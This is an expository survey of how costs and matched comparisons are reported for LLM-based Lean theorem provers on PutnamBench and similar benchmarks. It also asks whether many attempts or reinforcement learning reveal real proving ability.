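Results at several caps show how the price of further proofs rises. With GPT-5.5 on PutnamBench, h1 solved 588 problems at an average cost of $5.28, 642 at $6.63 and 670 at $9.17. Each additional proof cost about $17 going from 588 to 642 and about $61 going from 642 to 670.

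### Counting the cost of failures

Cost conditional on success averages only the searches that found a proof. Cost including failures averages all of them. Moalla and colleagues illustrate conditional cost with a hypothetical attempt that has an 80% chance of finding a proof after $1, a 10% chance of finding one after $100, and a 10% chance of spending $100 and failing. The conditional cost is

(0.8 × $1 + 0.1 × $100) / 0.9 = $12

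Including the failures adds 0.1 × $100 to the spending and removes the division by 0.9, which gives $20.80.

Now suppose the operator runs two such attempts in parallel, both spending at the same rate, and stops both as soon as one succeeds. The chance that at least one finds the quick proof is 1 − 0.2² = 96%, and the pair then costs $2. There is a 1% chance that both fail, at a cost of $200. In the remaining 3% of cases, the pair finds a proof after spending $200. The conditional cost is

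(0.96 × $2 + 0.03 × $200) / 0.99 = $8

The cost including failures is $9.92. Two attempts cost less than one by either measure, because when one attempt finds a proof quickly, the other stops before its search can become expensive. The cost conditional on success falls by only a third, while the cost including failures falls by more than half.

Conditional cost, which counts only solved problems, and average cost over all problems can also rank provers in opposite orders. Suppose prover C solves 10% of problems for $1 each, prover D solves 90% for $20 each, and both spend $100 on every problem they fail to solve. C has the lower conditional cost, $1 compared with $20, but it averages $90.10 over all problems, compared with $28 for D.

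Another convention is to divide the total cost by the number of proofs found. Goedel-Architect's pass@1 run on PutnamBench cost $294, or $0.58 per proof. The average cost was $0.44 over all problems, $0.21 for solved problems and $1.14 for unsolved ones, which accounted for nearly two thirds of the total.

In *Numina Fuse*, Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) use cost per proof to choose a model for their formalisation software. They gave seven models one attempt at each of 52 lemmas. Each model solved between 45 and 52, and these scores were too close to rank most of them, but cost per proof ranged from 4 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash to 53 cents with Claude Opus 4.8.

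FormalQualBench results usually give costs conditional on success, which can omit most of the spending. h1 with Opus 4.7 solved nine of the benchmark's theorems at an average of $43.92, or about $395 in all. Moalla and colleagues also spent $6,000, about fifteen times the cost of the nine proofs, on eleven failed attempts at a theorem that MerLean-Prover had solved. The $43.92 average excludes this spending.

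AlphaProof Nexus's published costs are also conditional on success, so Moalla and colleagues used the same measure to compare h1 with it. On five open Erdős problems, single h1 attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time at a conditional cost of $121, or $138 with failures included. On a sixth, Erdős 125, every h1 attempt timed out, so the conditional cost is undefined.

### Published costs on PutnamBench

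Published results for PutnamBench use all of these conventions. The solve counts below are out of 672 unless the table gives another total.

| Prover | Solved | Cost per problem | What the average covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover, November 2025 | 500 of 660 | $23 | Solved problems only | Logical Intelligence |
| Aleph Prover, December 2025 | 637 | $54 | Solved problems only | Logical Intelligence |
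| Aleph Prover, January 2026 | 668 | $68 | Solved problems only | Logical Intelligence |
| Aleph Prover, August 2026 | 672 | $73.98 | All problems, without attempts made before statements were corrected | Logical Intelligence |
| Humanfia, GPT-5.5 | 670 | $44.60 | All problems | Moalla and colleagues |
| Humanfia, GPT-5.6 Sol | 672 | $44.50 | All problems | Moalla and colleagues |
| Goedel-Architect, pass@1 | 508 | $0.44 | All problems | Chung and colleagues |
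| Goedel-Architect, pass@4 with informal proofs | 597 | $1.47 | All problems | Chung and colleagues |
| Hilbert | 462 of 660 | About $244 | An estimate from the successful proofs of another run | Chung and colleagues |
| h1, GPT-5.5, one run | 670 | $9.17 | All problems | Moalla and colleagues |
| h1, GPT-5.5, with 16 extra attempts | 672 | $17.86 or $20.99 | All problems | Moalla and colleagues |

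Aleph Prover's first figure excludes any spending on the 160 problems it had not yet solved. Later reports show what some of those problems cost when its operators tried again with more money. If each average covers every problem solved up to that date, the 137 problems added in December cost about $167 each, the next 31 about $356 each, and the last four about $1,070 each. The highest cost for a single problem rose from $377 in December to $1,468.74 in August. An average of $73.98 does not show how widely costs varied between problems.

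Humanfia's costs are averaged over every problem in the benchmark, so they are closer to the h1 convention than Aleph Prover's first three figures are. Moalla and colleagues plot all these results on the same cost axis and explain the differences in an appendix. A reader who sees only the plot would compare averages over solved problems with averages that include failures.

The table pairs Hilbert's score with a cost estimated from a different run. Hilbert solved 70% of the benchmark with many attempts per problem, but its developers did not track the computation for that run. They tracked it in a separate pass@1 run, which solved 55.9%. Nobody has published a cost for the 70% result. Chung and colleagues based their estimate of $244 on the pass@1 figures, which cover only successful proofs, and they acknowledge that it is too low. Their claim that Goedel-Architect costs up to 500 times less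 than comparable open systems therefore probably understates the difference in cost.

Dollar cost depends on token prices as well as the amount of work done. At Moalla and colleagues' prices, every type of token costs at least 35 times as much with Opus 4.5, which AxProverBase used, as with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Yet AxProverBase cost only 29 times as much per problem as Goedel-Architect. If those DeepSeek prices applied to Goedel-Architect, it must have used more tokens of at least one type than AxProverBase did, so its lower cost would come from the cheaper model rather than from doing less work.

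h1's result on the last two problems depends on an assumption about when the operator stops. After the main run, Moalla and colleagues made eight more attempts at each problem, using a newer version of the benchmark in which one of the two statements had been corrected. Seven attempts succeeded on one problem and one succeeded on the other. The 16 attempts cost $7,938.75, which raises the average over the whole benchmark from $9.17 to $20.99.

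The lower figure of $17.86 assumes that the attempts run in parallel and that the operator cancels the others once one succeeds. Moalla and colleagues calculated it by cutting off every attempt at the dollar cost of the cheapest success. In practice the attempts would spend at different rates, so cancelling them all at the same moment would give a different total. Under either assumption, the last two proofs cost thousands of dollars each. Even those costs may reflect good luck, because if the harder problem's true success rate is one in eight, eight new attempts would all fail about a third of the time.

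PutnamBench's leaderboard rules have not prevented these differences. In a 2024 copy of its instructions, PutnamBench invites results that come with a preprint or publication, but that condition doesn't make their costs comparable. Rute noted in January 2026 that newer results were only starting to include cost, and warned that factors such as economies of scale also affect those figures.

### A reporting checklist

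The cases above suggest what a paper should report alongside its solve rate:

- What one attempt may contain, including the maximum number of revisions, rounds and parallel agents. Goedel-Architect's pass@1 score could be 200 or 508 problems depending on the number of revisions.
- New input, cached input and output tokens for every model, including calls that plan or summarise. h1 used more tokens than AxProverBase on the same problems but cost about a quarter as much.
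- The price list and its date, with any assumptions about caching. Without them, readers can't tell whether MerLean-Prover's $118.35 is comparable with h1's costs.
- The number of parameters used per token, where the model is open. DeepSeek V4 Flash uses fewer than a twentieth of its parameters at a time, so its total size is misleading.
- Average cost over all problems, with failures included, even if the paper also gives a conditional cost for comparison with earlier work. Nearly two thirds of Goedel-Architect's spending went on problems it did not solve.
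- Solves at several cost caps, or the cost of each problem. Aleph Prover's overall average conceals how much its last few proofs cost.
- Elapsed time, the number of agents running at once, and the processor time used by Lean. Ten agents can finish in an hour and still do ten hours of work.
- The run that each cost comes from, including reruns, corrected statements and the rule for stopping. Hilbert's $244 comes from a different run than its 70%, and h1's final cost depends on when the operator cancels the remaining attempts.

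## Experiments with the model or the cost held fixed

Two provers on a leaderboard usually differ in model, budget and design, so their scores can't show which difference mattered. Some comparisons hold the model or the cost fixed, and most of these test the harness, which is the tools, prompts and control code around a model.

### Two explanations for a better score

Many recent provers have a harness that prescribes a workflow, such as Goedel-Architect's cycle of writing, proving and revising a blueprint. Chung and colleagues say they checked and found that differences in the underlying model did not explain Goedel-Architect's better results.

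Moalla and colleagues suspect that many gains credited to workflows come from stronger models or more compute. They cite the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. The code of their own prover, h1, keeps a model working but prescribes no plan. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* that the rapid improvement of models makes it hard to tell whether a new prover does better because of its architecture or the model inside it.

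h1's instructions advise the model to break complex problems into lemmas, sketch a proof with gaps, and then fill the gaps. Goedel-Architect enforces these same steps in code. Comparing the two therefore tests whether enforcing the steps helps, not whether the steps themselves help.

### A blueprint against a plain loop

Moalla and colleagues ran h1 once on all 672 PutnamBench problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model used in Goedel-Architect's main run. They also ran h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and, separately, without the summaries that a second model call writes after each rejected submission. The table compares their results with Goedel-Architect's. Costs are averages over all problems, and h1's DeepSeek costs are estimates.

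| Prover and models | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect, V4 Flash, one attempt | 508 | $0.44 |
| h1, V4 Flash, at a lower cap | 508 | $0.46 |
| h1 without summaries, V4 Flash, at a lower cap | 508 | $0.78 |
| h1 without summaries, V4 Flash, full run | 554 | $1.96 |
| Goedel-Architect, V4 Flash and V4 Pro, four attempts with informal proofs | 597 | $1.47 |
| h1, V4 Flash, full run | 598 | $1.08 |
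| Goedel-Architect, Gemini 3.1 Pro and V4 Pro | 642 | $5.80 |
| h1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a lower cap | 642 | $6.32 |

The first two rows are the closest match, since both provers use only V4 Flash and make one attempt. They solve the same number of problems at almost the same cost, so the blueprint seems to give no advantage over h1's loop at this budget.

Moalla and colleagues emphasise that h1 solved 598 problems at $1.08, while Goedel-Architect solved 597 at $1.47. They say both used the same model, but their appendix lists V4 Pro, the larger model in the same family, beside V4 Flash for Goedel-Architect. Chung and colleagues confirm that either model could write the informal proofs that guided those extra attempts. This makes h1's solve count more impressive, since h1 used neither V4 Pro nor a separate stage for informal proofs, but it also makes the costs harder to compare, because part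 of the $1.47 may have paid for a more expensive model.

The difference of 39 cents also depends on the assumption that 92% of h1's input came from a cache. If input made up half of h1's cost, a cache rate of 85% would have been enough to raise that cost from $1.08 to $1.47. There is good evidence that h1 did as well with a plain loop, but not that it did so at a lower cost.

In the last two rows, Goedel-Architect is slightly cheaper, although the models differ again. h1 later solved 670 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro at an average cost of $11.44.

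The rows without summaries show how much the outcome depends on which simple loop is used as the baseline. Against h1 without summaries, Goedel-Architect would have looked like a clear success for workflows, since it solved the same 508 problems at a little over half the cost. Chung and colleagues compared their prover with a weak baseline, a simple agent that could call tools while reasoning, and this made the blueprint look more necessary than it was. With V4 Flash, that agent solved 54.5% of a 200-problem subset in 32 attempts per problem, while h1 solved 89.0% of the full benchmark in one attempt per problem.

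### Two simple loops with the same model

AxProverBase is also a simple loop. In each round, a model can run one batch of searches before writing a complete proof. Lean checks the proof, and a second model checks it for attempts to cheat. If the proof fails either check, the first model adds lessons from the failure to its notes and starts the next round.

Requena and colleagues added the parts of this loop one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems. Returning Lean's errors to the model helped most, a memory of earlier rounds came second, and search tools helped least. With notes written by the model, the system proved 7% more theorems at 20% lower total cost than with a record of the model's last five attempts. Each result is an average of two runs, or three for the complete system, so these experiments are less vulnerable to luck than most in this field.

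Moalla and colleagues compared AxProverBase and h1 on the same 100 problems, using Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 limit. AxProverBase solved 18 problems, and h1 solved 69, including those 18. They repeated the comparison in five other model settings, and h1 did better each time.

A gap of 51 problems is far too large to be luck, but part of it comes from invalid imports. A Lean file begins with import lines that load the libraries it needs, and with Gemini 3 Flash, 42.2% of AxProverBase's failed compilations stopped at an invalid import. h1 avoids this error by loading all of Mathlib in advance. On one problem from the 1972 Putnam, AxProverBase spent $20.01 on 287 compilations, of which 175 failed on imports and 84 on syntax. h1 solved the same problem for $0.15 with 20 small edits.

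With Opus 4.5, bad imports caused only 0.6% of AxProverBase's failures, so its result with Gemini 3 Flash probably exaggerates the difference between the two designs. AxProverBase solved 54.7% of the full benchmark with Opus 4.5 in its developers' run, while h1 solved 61 of the 100 problems with the same model and the $20 limit. The problems and budgets differ, but the gap appears to be much smaller with a stronger model.

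Moalla and colleagues also excluded AxProverBase proofs that used the tactic `native_decide`, which their own validator forbids. This removed 35 proofs over nine runs. Even if all 35 had come from the Gemini 3 Flash run, counting them would have given AxProverBase only 53 solves.

No single feature of h1 accounts for the rest of the gap. Without library search, separate tests of proof fragments, or Lean's tool for inspecting goals and definitions, h1 solved 49 problems. When it had to stop and summarise after every step, it solved 50. Search mattered much more in h1 than in AxProverBase, probably because h1 can act on what it finds over many steps, while AxProverBase gets one batch of searches before it must write a whole proof. A component's measured value in one harness may therefore not carry over to another.

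The harness can reverse the ranking of two models. Opus 4.5 did better than Gemini 3 Flash in AxProverBase, but in h1, within the $20 limit, Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 problems and Opus solved 61. Gemini's tokens cost about a tenth as much as Opus's, so it could do more work within the limit, and h1 was better than AxProverBase at turning that extra work into proofs.

A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, separates the tools' effect from the loop's. All three versions used Claude Opus 4.8.

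| Harness | PutnamBench subset (100) | FATE-X (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with its own tools | 81 | 63 |
| Claude Code with h1's prompt and Lean tools | 95 | 73 |
| h1 | 99 | 83 |

On FATE-X, the prompt and tools closed half of the gap. Claude Code can still stop without checking its proof, or repeat itself after a rejection. It submitted the same file 170 times on one FATE-X problem, which h1 solved after revising its proof 17 times. Moalla and colleagues also examined 30 problems that h1 had solved and the original Claude Code had stopped working on without an accepted proof. On 28 of them, Claude Code had left a file that the validator rejected.

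These results complicate the "bitter lesson", because the design of a harness matters a great deal even when the harness prescribes no workflow. Moalla and colleagues accept this and recommend putting human effort into the model's interface with Lean while leaving proof strategy to the model.

### One long attempt or several shorter ones

An operator with $300 for a problem can spend it all on one attempt or divide it among several. Requena and colleagues found that independent whole proofs were a poor use of money for Opus 4.5, because extra samples barely helped on theorems it rarely proved on the first try. A loop that revised its proofs did much better. The choice is harder when each attempt is itself a loop that can change its approach.

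AlphaProof Nexus, which comes in two versions, provides a test on research problems. The basic version is a single agent working in a loop. *OEIS Open* (2026), which describes a simpler agent for conjectures about integer sequences, reports that the full version keeps a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but still have gaps. Agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro modify the sketches and can pass individual gaps to AlphaProof, which searches for proofs step by step. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps and passes validation.

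According to Moalla and colleagues, Nexus's developers found that their basic agent could match or beat the full version at lower cost, but only if they ran it enough times. Moalla and colleagues asked whether one longer attempt could do the same. They ran h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on six problems posed by Paul Erdős, 16 times each. Nexus's developers had reported on each of these problems individually.

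On five of the six, a single h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average of $121 per success. Three attempts by basic Nexus succeeded 75.4% of the time at $191 per success, and one attempt by full Nexus succeeded 76% of the time at $317 per success, not counting AlphaProof. Nexus's developers did not publish what they spent on failures, so total cost can be compared only among h1 attempts. Including failures, one long h1 attempt cost $138 on average, while three parallel attempts cost $202 to reach at least the same success rate.

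Suppose every dollar spent on an attempt has the same chance of producing a proof, however much the attempt has already cost. Three $50 attempts would then succeed as often as one $150 attempt, and would cost the same on average if all three stopped once one of them found a proof. One long attempt is better if early work makes later work more productive, while several short ones are better if attempts tend to get stuck on a bad idea. The gap between $138 and $202 suggests that h1's later work usually benefited from its earlier work.

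The evidence comes from very few problems, however. An 82.5% success rate means 66 of the 80 attempts succeeded. The published success rates for three and six attempts imply that ten of the 14 failures were on a single problem. On the other four, 60 of the 64 attempts succeeded, so repetition could add little. On Erdős 152, a question about sets of integers, the advantage depended on the budget. At an average cost of around $483, groups of ten attempts did better than smaller groups. Moalla and colleagues conclude that the right balance is hard to set in advance.

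The sixth problem, Erdős 125, is missing from these averages because all 16 h1 attempts timed out. Full Nexus solved it in half of its attempts, and basic Nexus had only a 10% chance of solving it in ten. Moalla and colleagues had a technical reason to leave the problem out, since h1 has no cost per success there, but doing so removed the clearest case for a workflow. Success rates over all six problems are closer:

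| Attempts per problem | h1 | Nexus, basic | Nexus, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 35.7% | 71.7% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 63.4% | – |
| 6 | 82.9% | 76.1% | – |
| 10 | 83.3% | 81.8% | – |

These are final success rates, and the attempts had different budgets. With one attempt, full Nexus leads h1 by a margin too small to mean much. With ten attempts, basic Nexus almost catches up with h1, so h1's advantage over basic Nexus is mostly that h1 needs fewer attempts.

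Moalla and colleagues attribute the timeouts on Erdős 125 to h1's interface with Lean, which they could improve without adding a workflow. That may be right, but they haven't shown that h1 would find a proof with a better interface.

A longer attempt also helps only if the model keeps trying. Moalla and colleagues replaced h1's detailed instructions, which tell the model never to give up on the grounds that a problem is open, with one-line prompts. With a limit of $150 per attempt, six attempts with the short prompts did worse on the six problems than one attempt with the detailed instructions.

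### Deciding when to abandon an attempt

A prover could save money by stopping early on attempts that are not worth continuing. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich tested this idea in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*. In their prover, a general-purpose model breaks a theorem into lemmas. The 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 then tries to prove the theorem from the lemmas, and afterwards the lemmas themselves. The usual policy allows every target a fixed number of attempts before the prover tries a new set of lemmas. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues replaced it with a small statistical model, called a router, that determines after each failure whether to try again.

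The router estimates the chance q that the next attempt will succeed and its cost c in output tokens. It continues if

q − λc > 0

where λ sets how much the operator cares about cost. The estimate of q depends on the number of attempts so far, how similar the failed proofs are to each other, and how varied Lean's error messages are. For a target with average values of all three, the published coefficients put q at about 0.8%. With λ set to 4 × 10⁻⁷, the router would pay for another attempt if it expected the attempt to take fewer than about 19,000 tokens. If the errors were more varied than average by one standard deviation, q would rise to about 2.1% and the limit to about 54,000 tokens. Varied errors are a good sign, the researchers suggest, because a prover that keeps making the same mistake is probably stuck.

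The router was trained on 42 PutnamBench problems and tested on 43 others. At equal accuracy, it used 28.9% less computation than the fixed policy, on average across the budgets tested. At one high budget, the fixed policy solved 44.0% of the problems, and the router solved 43.6% with 28% less computation. A router given each target's true success rate would have saved 62.0%, so better predictions could save much more. Even a router that used only the number of attempts saved 13.1%.

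Both sides use the same prover and models, so this is the cleanest comparison of the group. The researchers generated 64 attempts for each target in advance and replayed them in different orders, which reduced the effect of luck within each problem. But the test set has only 43 problems, so the saving could be quite different on another set. They tested the router with only one prover and did not count Lean's running time.

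Giving up early is consistent with h1's success with persistence. The ETH prover starts each attempt afresh, so its failed attempts don't help later ones, whereas h1 keeps its working file and notes. The router also gives up only on a set of lemmas, after which the prover can try the same theorem with new ones.

### A larger model against more attempts

Rögnvaldsson and colleagues also compared the 8B and 32B versions of Goedel-Prover-V2 when each wrote whole proofs without any workflow. They measured computation as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of output tokens. The 32B model solved 40% of their 85 problems with 8.15 million of these units per problem. The 8B model solved 20% with 9.66 million, which means it wrote almost five times as many tokens per problem.

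The choice of problems exaggerates this difference, because the 32B model had already solved all 85. On the full benchmark with 32 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2 reports 43 solves for the 32B model and 25 for the 8B. Each of the larger model's attempts takes about four times as much computation if the proofs are equally long, so the 8B model could make about 128 attempts for the same total. It would have to solve 18 more problems to catch up, which seems unlikely, since it solved only 23 of the 85 selected problems with 256 attempts. The larger model is probably still the better choice here, though perhaps not by a factor of two.

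The lemma workflow raised the 8B model's total from 23 problems to 48. Some of that gain may come from GPT-OSS-20B, the 20-billion-parameter model that planned the proofs. The workflow could also make up to 64 attempts at each target for each of eight sets of lemmas, so the two totals come from different amounts of work. Averaged over a range of budgets, the workflow's solve rate was still about 23% below that of the 32B model writing whole proofs. On these problems, using a larger model helped more than adding a workflow to a small one, although the choice of problems again favours the larger model.

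Moalla and colleagues' results on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition show a similar pattern, with the change of model adding more solves than the change of harness. Using Opus 4.5, Numina-Lean-Agent solved four problems when it had no separate model for informal proofs, and h1 solved seven. Replacing Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 in h1 raised the number solved to twelve and cut the total cost from $1,429 to $565.

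### Doubts that apply to all the comparisons

Two provers that use the same model may run it at different levels of reasoning effort. With Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort, h1 solved 89 of the 100 PutnamBench problems at an average cost of $20.63. At high effort, it solved 99 at an average of $5.34, because better proofs needed fewer rounds of correction. This setting alone could produce a difference this large between two systems described as using the same model, so a matched comparison should report the reasoning effort as well as the model's name.

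The model may also have seen the problems before, since PutnamBench draws on past competitions whose solutions are widely available. Prior exposure would help both sides of a matched comparison, but perhaps not equally. A model that remembers the main idea of a proof needs less help from a workflow to find it, so exposure could make simple loops look better than they would on new problems. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't measure it. Their results on the 2025 Putnam partly address the concern, because they chose Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as models that predate the problems or their solutions. But h1's lead over the reduced version of Numina there is only three problems and comes from single runs.

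In nearly all of these experiments, developers were also testing their own prover. Developers know how to get good results from their own system and may miss an easy improvement to someone else's. Moalla and colleagues took some precautions, such as restarting Claude Code when it failed for technical reasons and allowing it more time when its time limit had cut runs short. They also disclosed a mistake that put h1 at a disadvantage, which was that it ran without summaries in two of the tests with DeepSeek V4 Flash. No independent group has yet repeated the main comparisons.

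### Where workflows still lead

Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with workflows on 707 problems and found two that only a workflow solved when both used the same model. These were Erdős 125 and BurnsidePrimeDegree, a theorem about groups from FormalQualBench. With Opus 4.7, MerLean-Prover split BurnsidePrimeDegree into a tree of 32 statements and proved it in 3 hours and 12 minutes. h1 failed with the same model in eleven attempts totaling 255 hours, but proved the theorem with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Moalla and colleagues take this as a sign that better models will make workflows less necessary, though they concede that MerLean-Prover would probably improve with a newer model too.

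Finding only two exceptions in 707 problems is weaker evidence than it seems, because 672 of the problems are from PutnamBench, where the best provers now solve nearly everything. A benchmark on which both kinds of prover eventually succeed can show differences in cost, but it provides little evidence about which kind can solve harder problems. Only a few dozen of the 707 problems were hard enough to test that.

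Workflows can also save time by working on several parts of a proof at once. On the 2025 Putnam, the full Numina system took 3,889 minutes over all 12 problems, and h1 with GPT-5.2 took 9,636. The two systems used different models, so the workflow may not explain the whole difference. On FormalQualBench, h1's simple loop was faster than MerLean-Prover when both used Opus 4.7. Under the four-hour limit, h1's successful runs averaged 43 minutes and MerLean-Prover's averaged 1 hour and 42 minutes, although MerLean-Prover solved one more theorem.

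Changing the workflow can also lower the cost. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) compares four systems on one program verification problem, with the same model, prices and limits. CoCo-Prover, which coordinates several agents, found a proof for $2.36. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found one of similar size for $8.67, and AxProverBase cost $5.48 and found no proof. More than three quarters of Codex's cost came from rereading cached text, because its conversation grew at every step. These results cover a single problem and were reported by CoCo-Prover's developers, and the comparison did not include h1.

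h1 also works on only one file at a time. Moalla and colleagues accept that formalising a whole textbook, or a proof as long as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, requires many files and agents that share results. They would add these without fixing how the agents must cooperate, but they have not yet tested such a system against a prescribed workflow.

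## Experiments on whether many attempts reveal ability or luck

With unlimited attempts, random typing would eventually prove every theorem that has a proof. So would a short program that had Lean check more and more possible texts, with more and more time for each. A solve count without a budget is therefore no evidence of skill.

### Why 8,192 attempts are not blind search

A 200-token proof from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of 50,000^200 possible texts, or about 2^3,100, so singling it out takes about 3,100 bits of information. Sampling 8,192 (2^13) texts and using Lean to find the correct one supplies only 13 of those bits, and the rest have to come from the model.

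A model must write a particular proof about once in 8,192 tries to have a 63% chance of finding it in 8,192 attempts. If the proof is 200 tokens long, the model must give each correct next token a probability of about 96% on average, compared with 1 in 50,000 for blind search.

The calculation assumes that only one text is a valid proof, but real theorems have many proofs, since a prover can rename variables, reorder steps or use a different argument. Even so, blind search would have the same 63% chance only if one in every 8,192 possible texts were a valid proof. Requiring just one specific token makes valid proofs rarer than that. Even if the tactic `omega` were one token and a complete proof by itself, 8,192 randomly chosen tokens would include it only 15% of the time.

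### Standard tactics without a model

Blind search is much more effective over tactics than over tokens. Twenty tactics that take no arguments make 8,000 three-step sequences, so 8,192 attempts are enough to try them all. Many tactics also do a lot of searching themselves. A prover's score may therefore include theorems that Lean's automation could have proved without a model.

Letson and colleagues measured this on their 1,000 unfinished proofs by running a list of standard tactics without a language model. The most productive were the general-purpose search tactics `grind` and `aesop`, and `exact?`, which looks for a single library result that finishes the proof.

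| Method | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 13.2% |
| Standard tactics, no model | 8.4% | – |
| Kimina-Prover 8B | 1.8% | 7.7% |

Kimina-Prover, a model trained to write Lean proofs, solved fewer tasks with 32 attempts than the tactics did on their own. The tactics solved at most 55% of the tasks that Opus solved with 32 attempts. The true overlap is smaller, because the tactics solved some tasks that none of the models did. Many of the tasks that only `exact?` solved came from teaching materials, where one existing theorem often completes an exercise.

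The tactic-only baseline also depends on the version of Lean. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) used an old version because several tactics have since become much more powerful. A prover may score higher on a newer version without being any better, so its score and the baseline should come from the same version.

### What a large-k score could mean

A high score at large k might show that a system can prove the theorems it solved, that it can do so reliably, or that it would do equally well on new theorems, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

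One accepted proof shows that a prover can produce it, but reliability depends on how often attempts succeed. Suppose a prover has a 1 in 8,192 chance of proving each of 100 theorems in one attempt. With 8,192 attempts per theorem, it would prove about 63 of them. If the whole test were repeated, the prover would again prove about 63, but only about 40 theorems would be proved both times, so the total is much more repeatable than the individual successes.

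Performance on new theorems depends on where the model got its 3,100 bits. It could have remembered the proof from its training data or worked it out. Extra attempts at the same theorem can't distinguish these cases, so testing this claim requires theorems whose proofs the model hasn't seen.

### Reinforcement learning on problems with final answers

Many provers are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This usually raises pass@1. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They compared models before and after such training on mathematics problems with final answers, programming, and mathematical questions about images, but not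 on formal proofs.

In all three areas, the trained models did better at small k, but the original models overtook them at larger k. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made models more reliable on problems they could already solve but taught them no new reasoning. The original model could also solve nearly all the problems that a trained model solved on the AIME, an American competition. By contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model raised scores at every k tested.

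Their conclusion depends on counting rare successes as ability. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning raises the success rate to one in two. The gain is about 9 bits, which is tiny compared with what the model already had. But someone who regards one success in 1,000 as luck could say that reinforcement learning created the ability.

A model can also reach a correct final answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning by hand on problems that the models rarely solved. On a set of school word problems, the original model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly. On the AIME, it had at least one for five of six problems, excluding a seventh that was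 ambiguous. Guessing doesn't seem to explain most of these successes, but the checks covered few problems.

Formal proofs are a cleaner test of whether many attempts reveal ability or luck, because there is no final answer to guess. A search may still find a Lean proof by luck, and a flawed formal statement may be easier to prove than the intended theorem, but Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

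### The same test in Lean

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, to train a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on 9,600 theorems. This version had already learned from existing proofs but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The model attempted 32 proofs of each theorem, and training made the accepted proofs more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Because GRPO compares attempts at the same theorem, the model learned nothing from a theorem when all 32 passed or all 32 failed.

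On 200 other theorems, the trained model did much better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem. Its lead then shrank, and it fell behind at the largest budgets, which went up to 512 attempts. The reversal that Yue and colleagues found can therefore happen even when guessing an answer is impossible. The size of the deficit at 512 attempts is uncertain because that score comes from a single trial in which each theorem is worth half a percentage point.

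To look for the cause, He and colleagues ranked correct proofs by how likely the original model was to write them. Training tended to raise the probability of the most likely proofs, but almost never that of the least likely.

Those rare proofs matter most at large k. If training multiplies every success rate by 1.2, a theorem with a 50% success rate gains 10 percentage points at pass@1 but nothing at pass@512, where success was already almost certain. A theorem with a success rate of 1 in 512 gains only 0.04 points at pass@1 but almost 7 at pass@512.

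He and colleagues then varied the reward for a correct proof, from 0.75 for the most common in each group of 32 to almost 1 for the rarest. They also changed training to keep the model closer to its original behaviour. On the 200 theorems, the two changes together substantially raised scores at large k and slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. The second change alone stopped the decline but did little more.

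They used the new reward in a larger training run and compared the result with DeepSeek's own models:

| Model | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 128 attempts | 200 theorems, 32 attempts | 200 theorems, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 49.2% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 49.2% | 51.2% | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| He and colleagues' new reward | 48.8% | 50.6% | 84.3% | 88.8% |

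DeepSeek's trained model was still ahead of the original at 128 attempts on both sets of theorems. Its developers had also found gains at every k they tested and took them as a real improvement in ability. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always lower a prover's score at large k, at least up to 128 attempts. On miniF2F, the original needed 128 attempts to match the trained model's score at 32, so training helped about as much as making four times as many attempts. The larger gain on the other 200 theorems is harder to interpret because DeepSeek hasn't released its training data, which may have included some of those theorems.

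The new reward did 1.3 points better than DeepSeek's training on the 200 theorems at 128 attempts and 0.6 points worse on miniF2F. These gaps are only a little larger than the variation between trials, so neither ranking is certain. The result does show that reinforcement learning with a different reward can avoid the loss at large k.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers another explanation for such losses. If a model's success rate on a problem is 1%, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Training therefore rarely has a correct attempt to reinforce, while updates from easier problems keep changing the same network and may make the model lose its rare successes. In He and colleagues' experiment, training gave little reinforcement to rare proofs even when the model had written them, so both effects could contribute to the losses.

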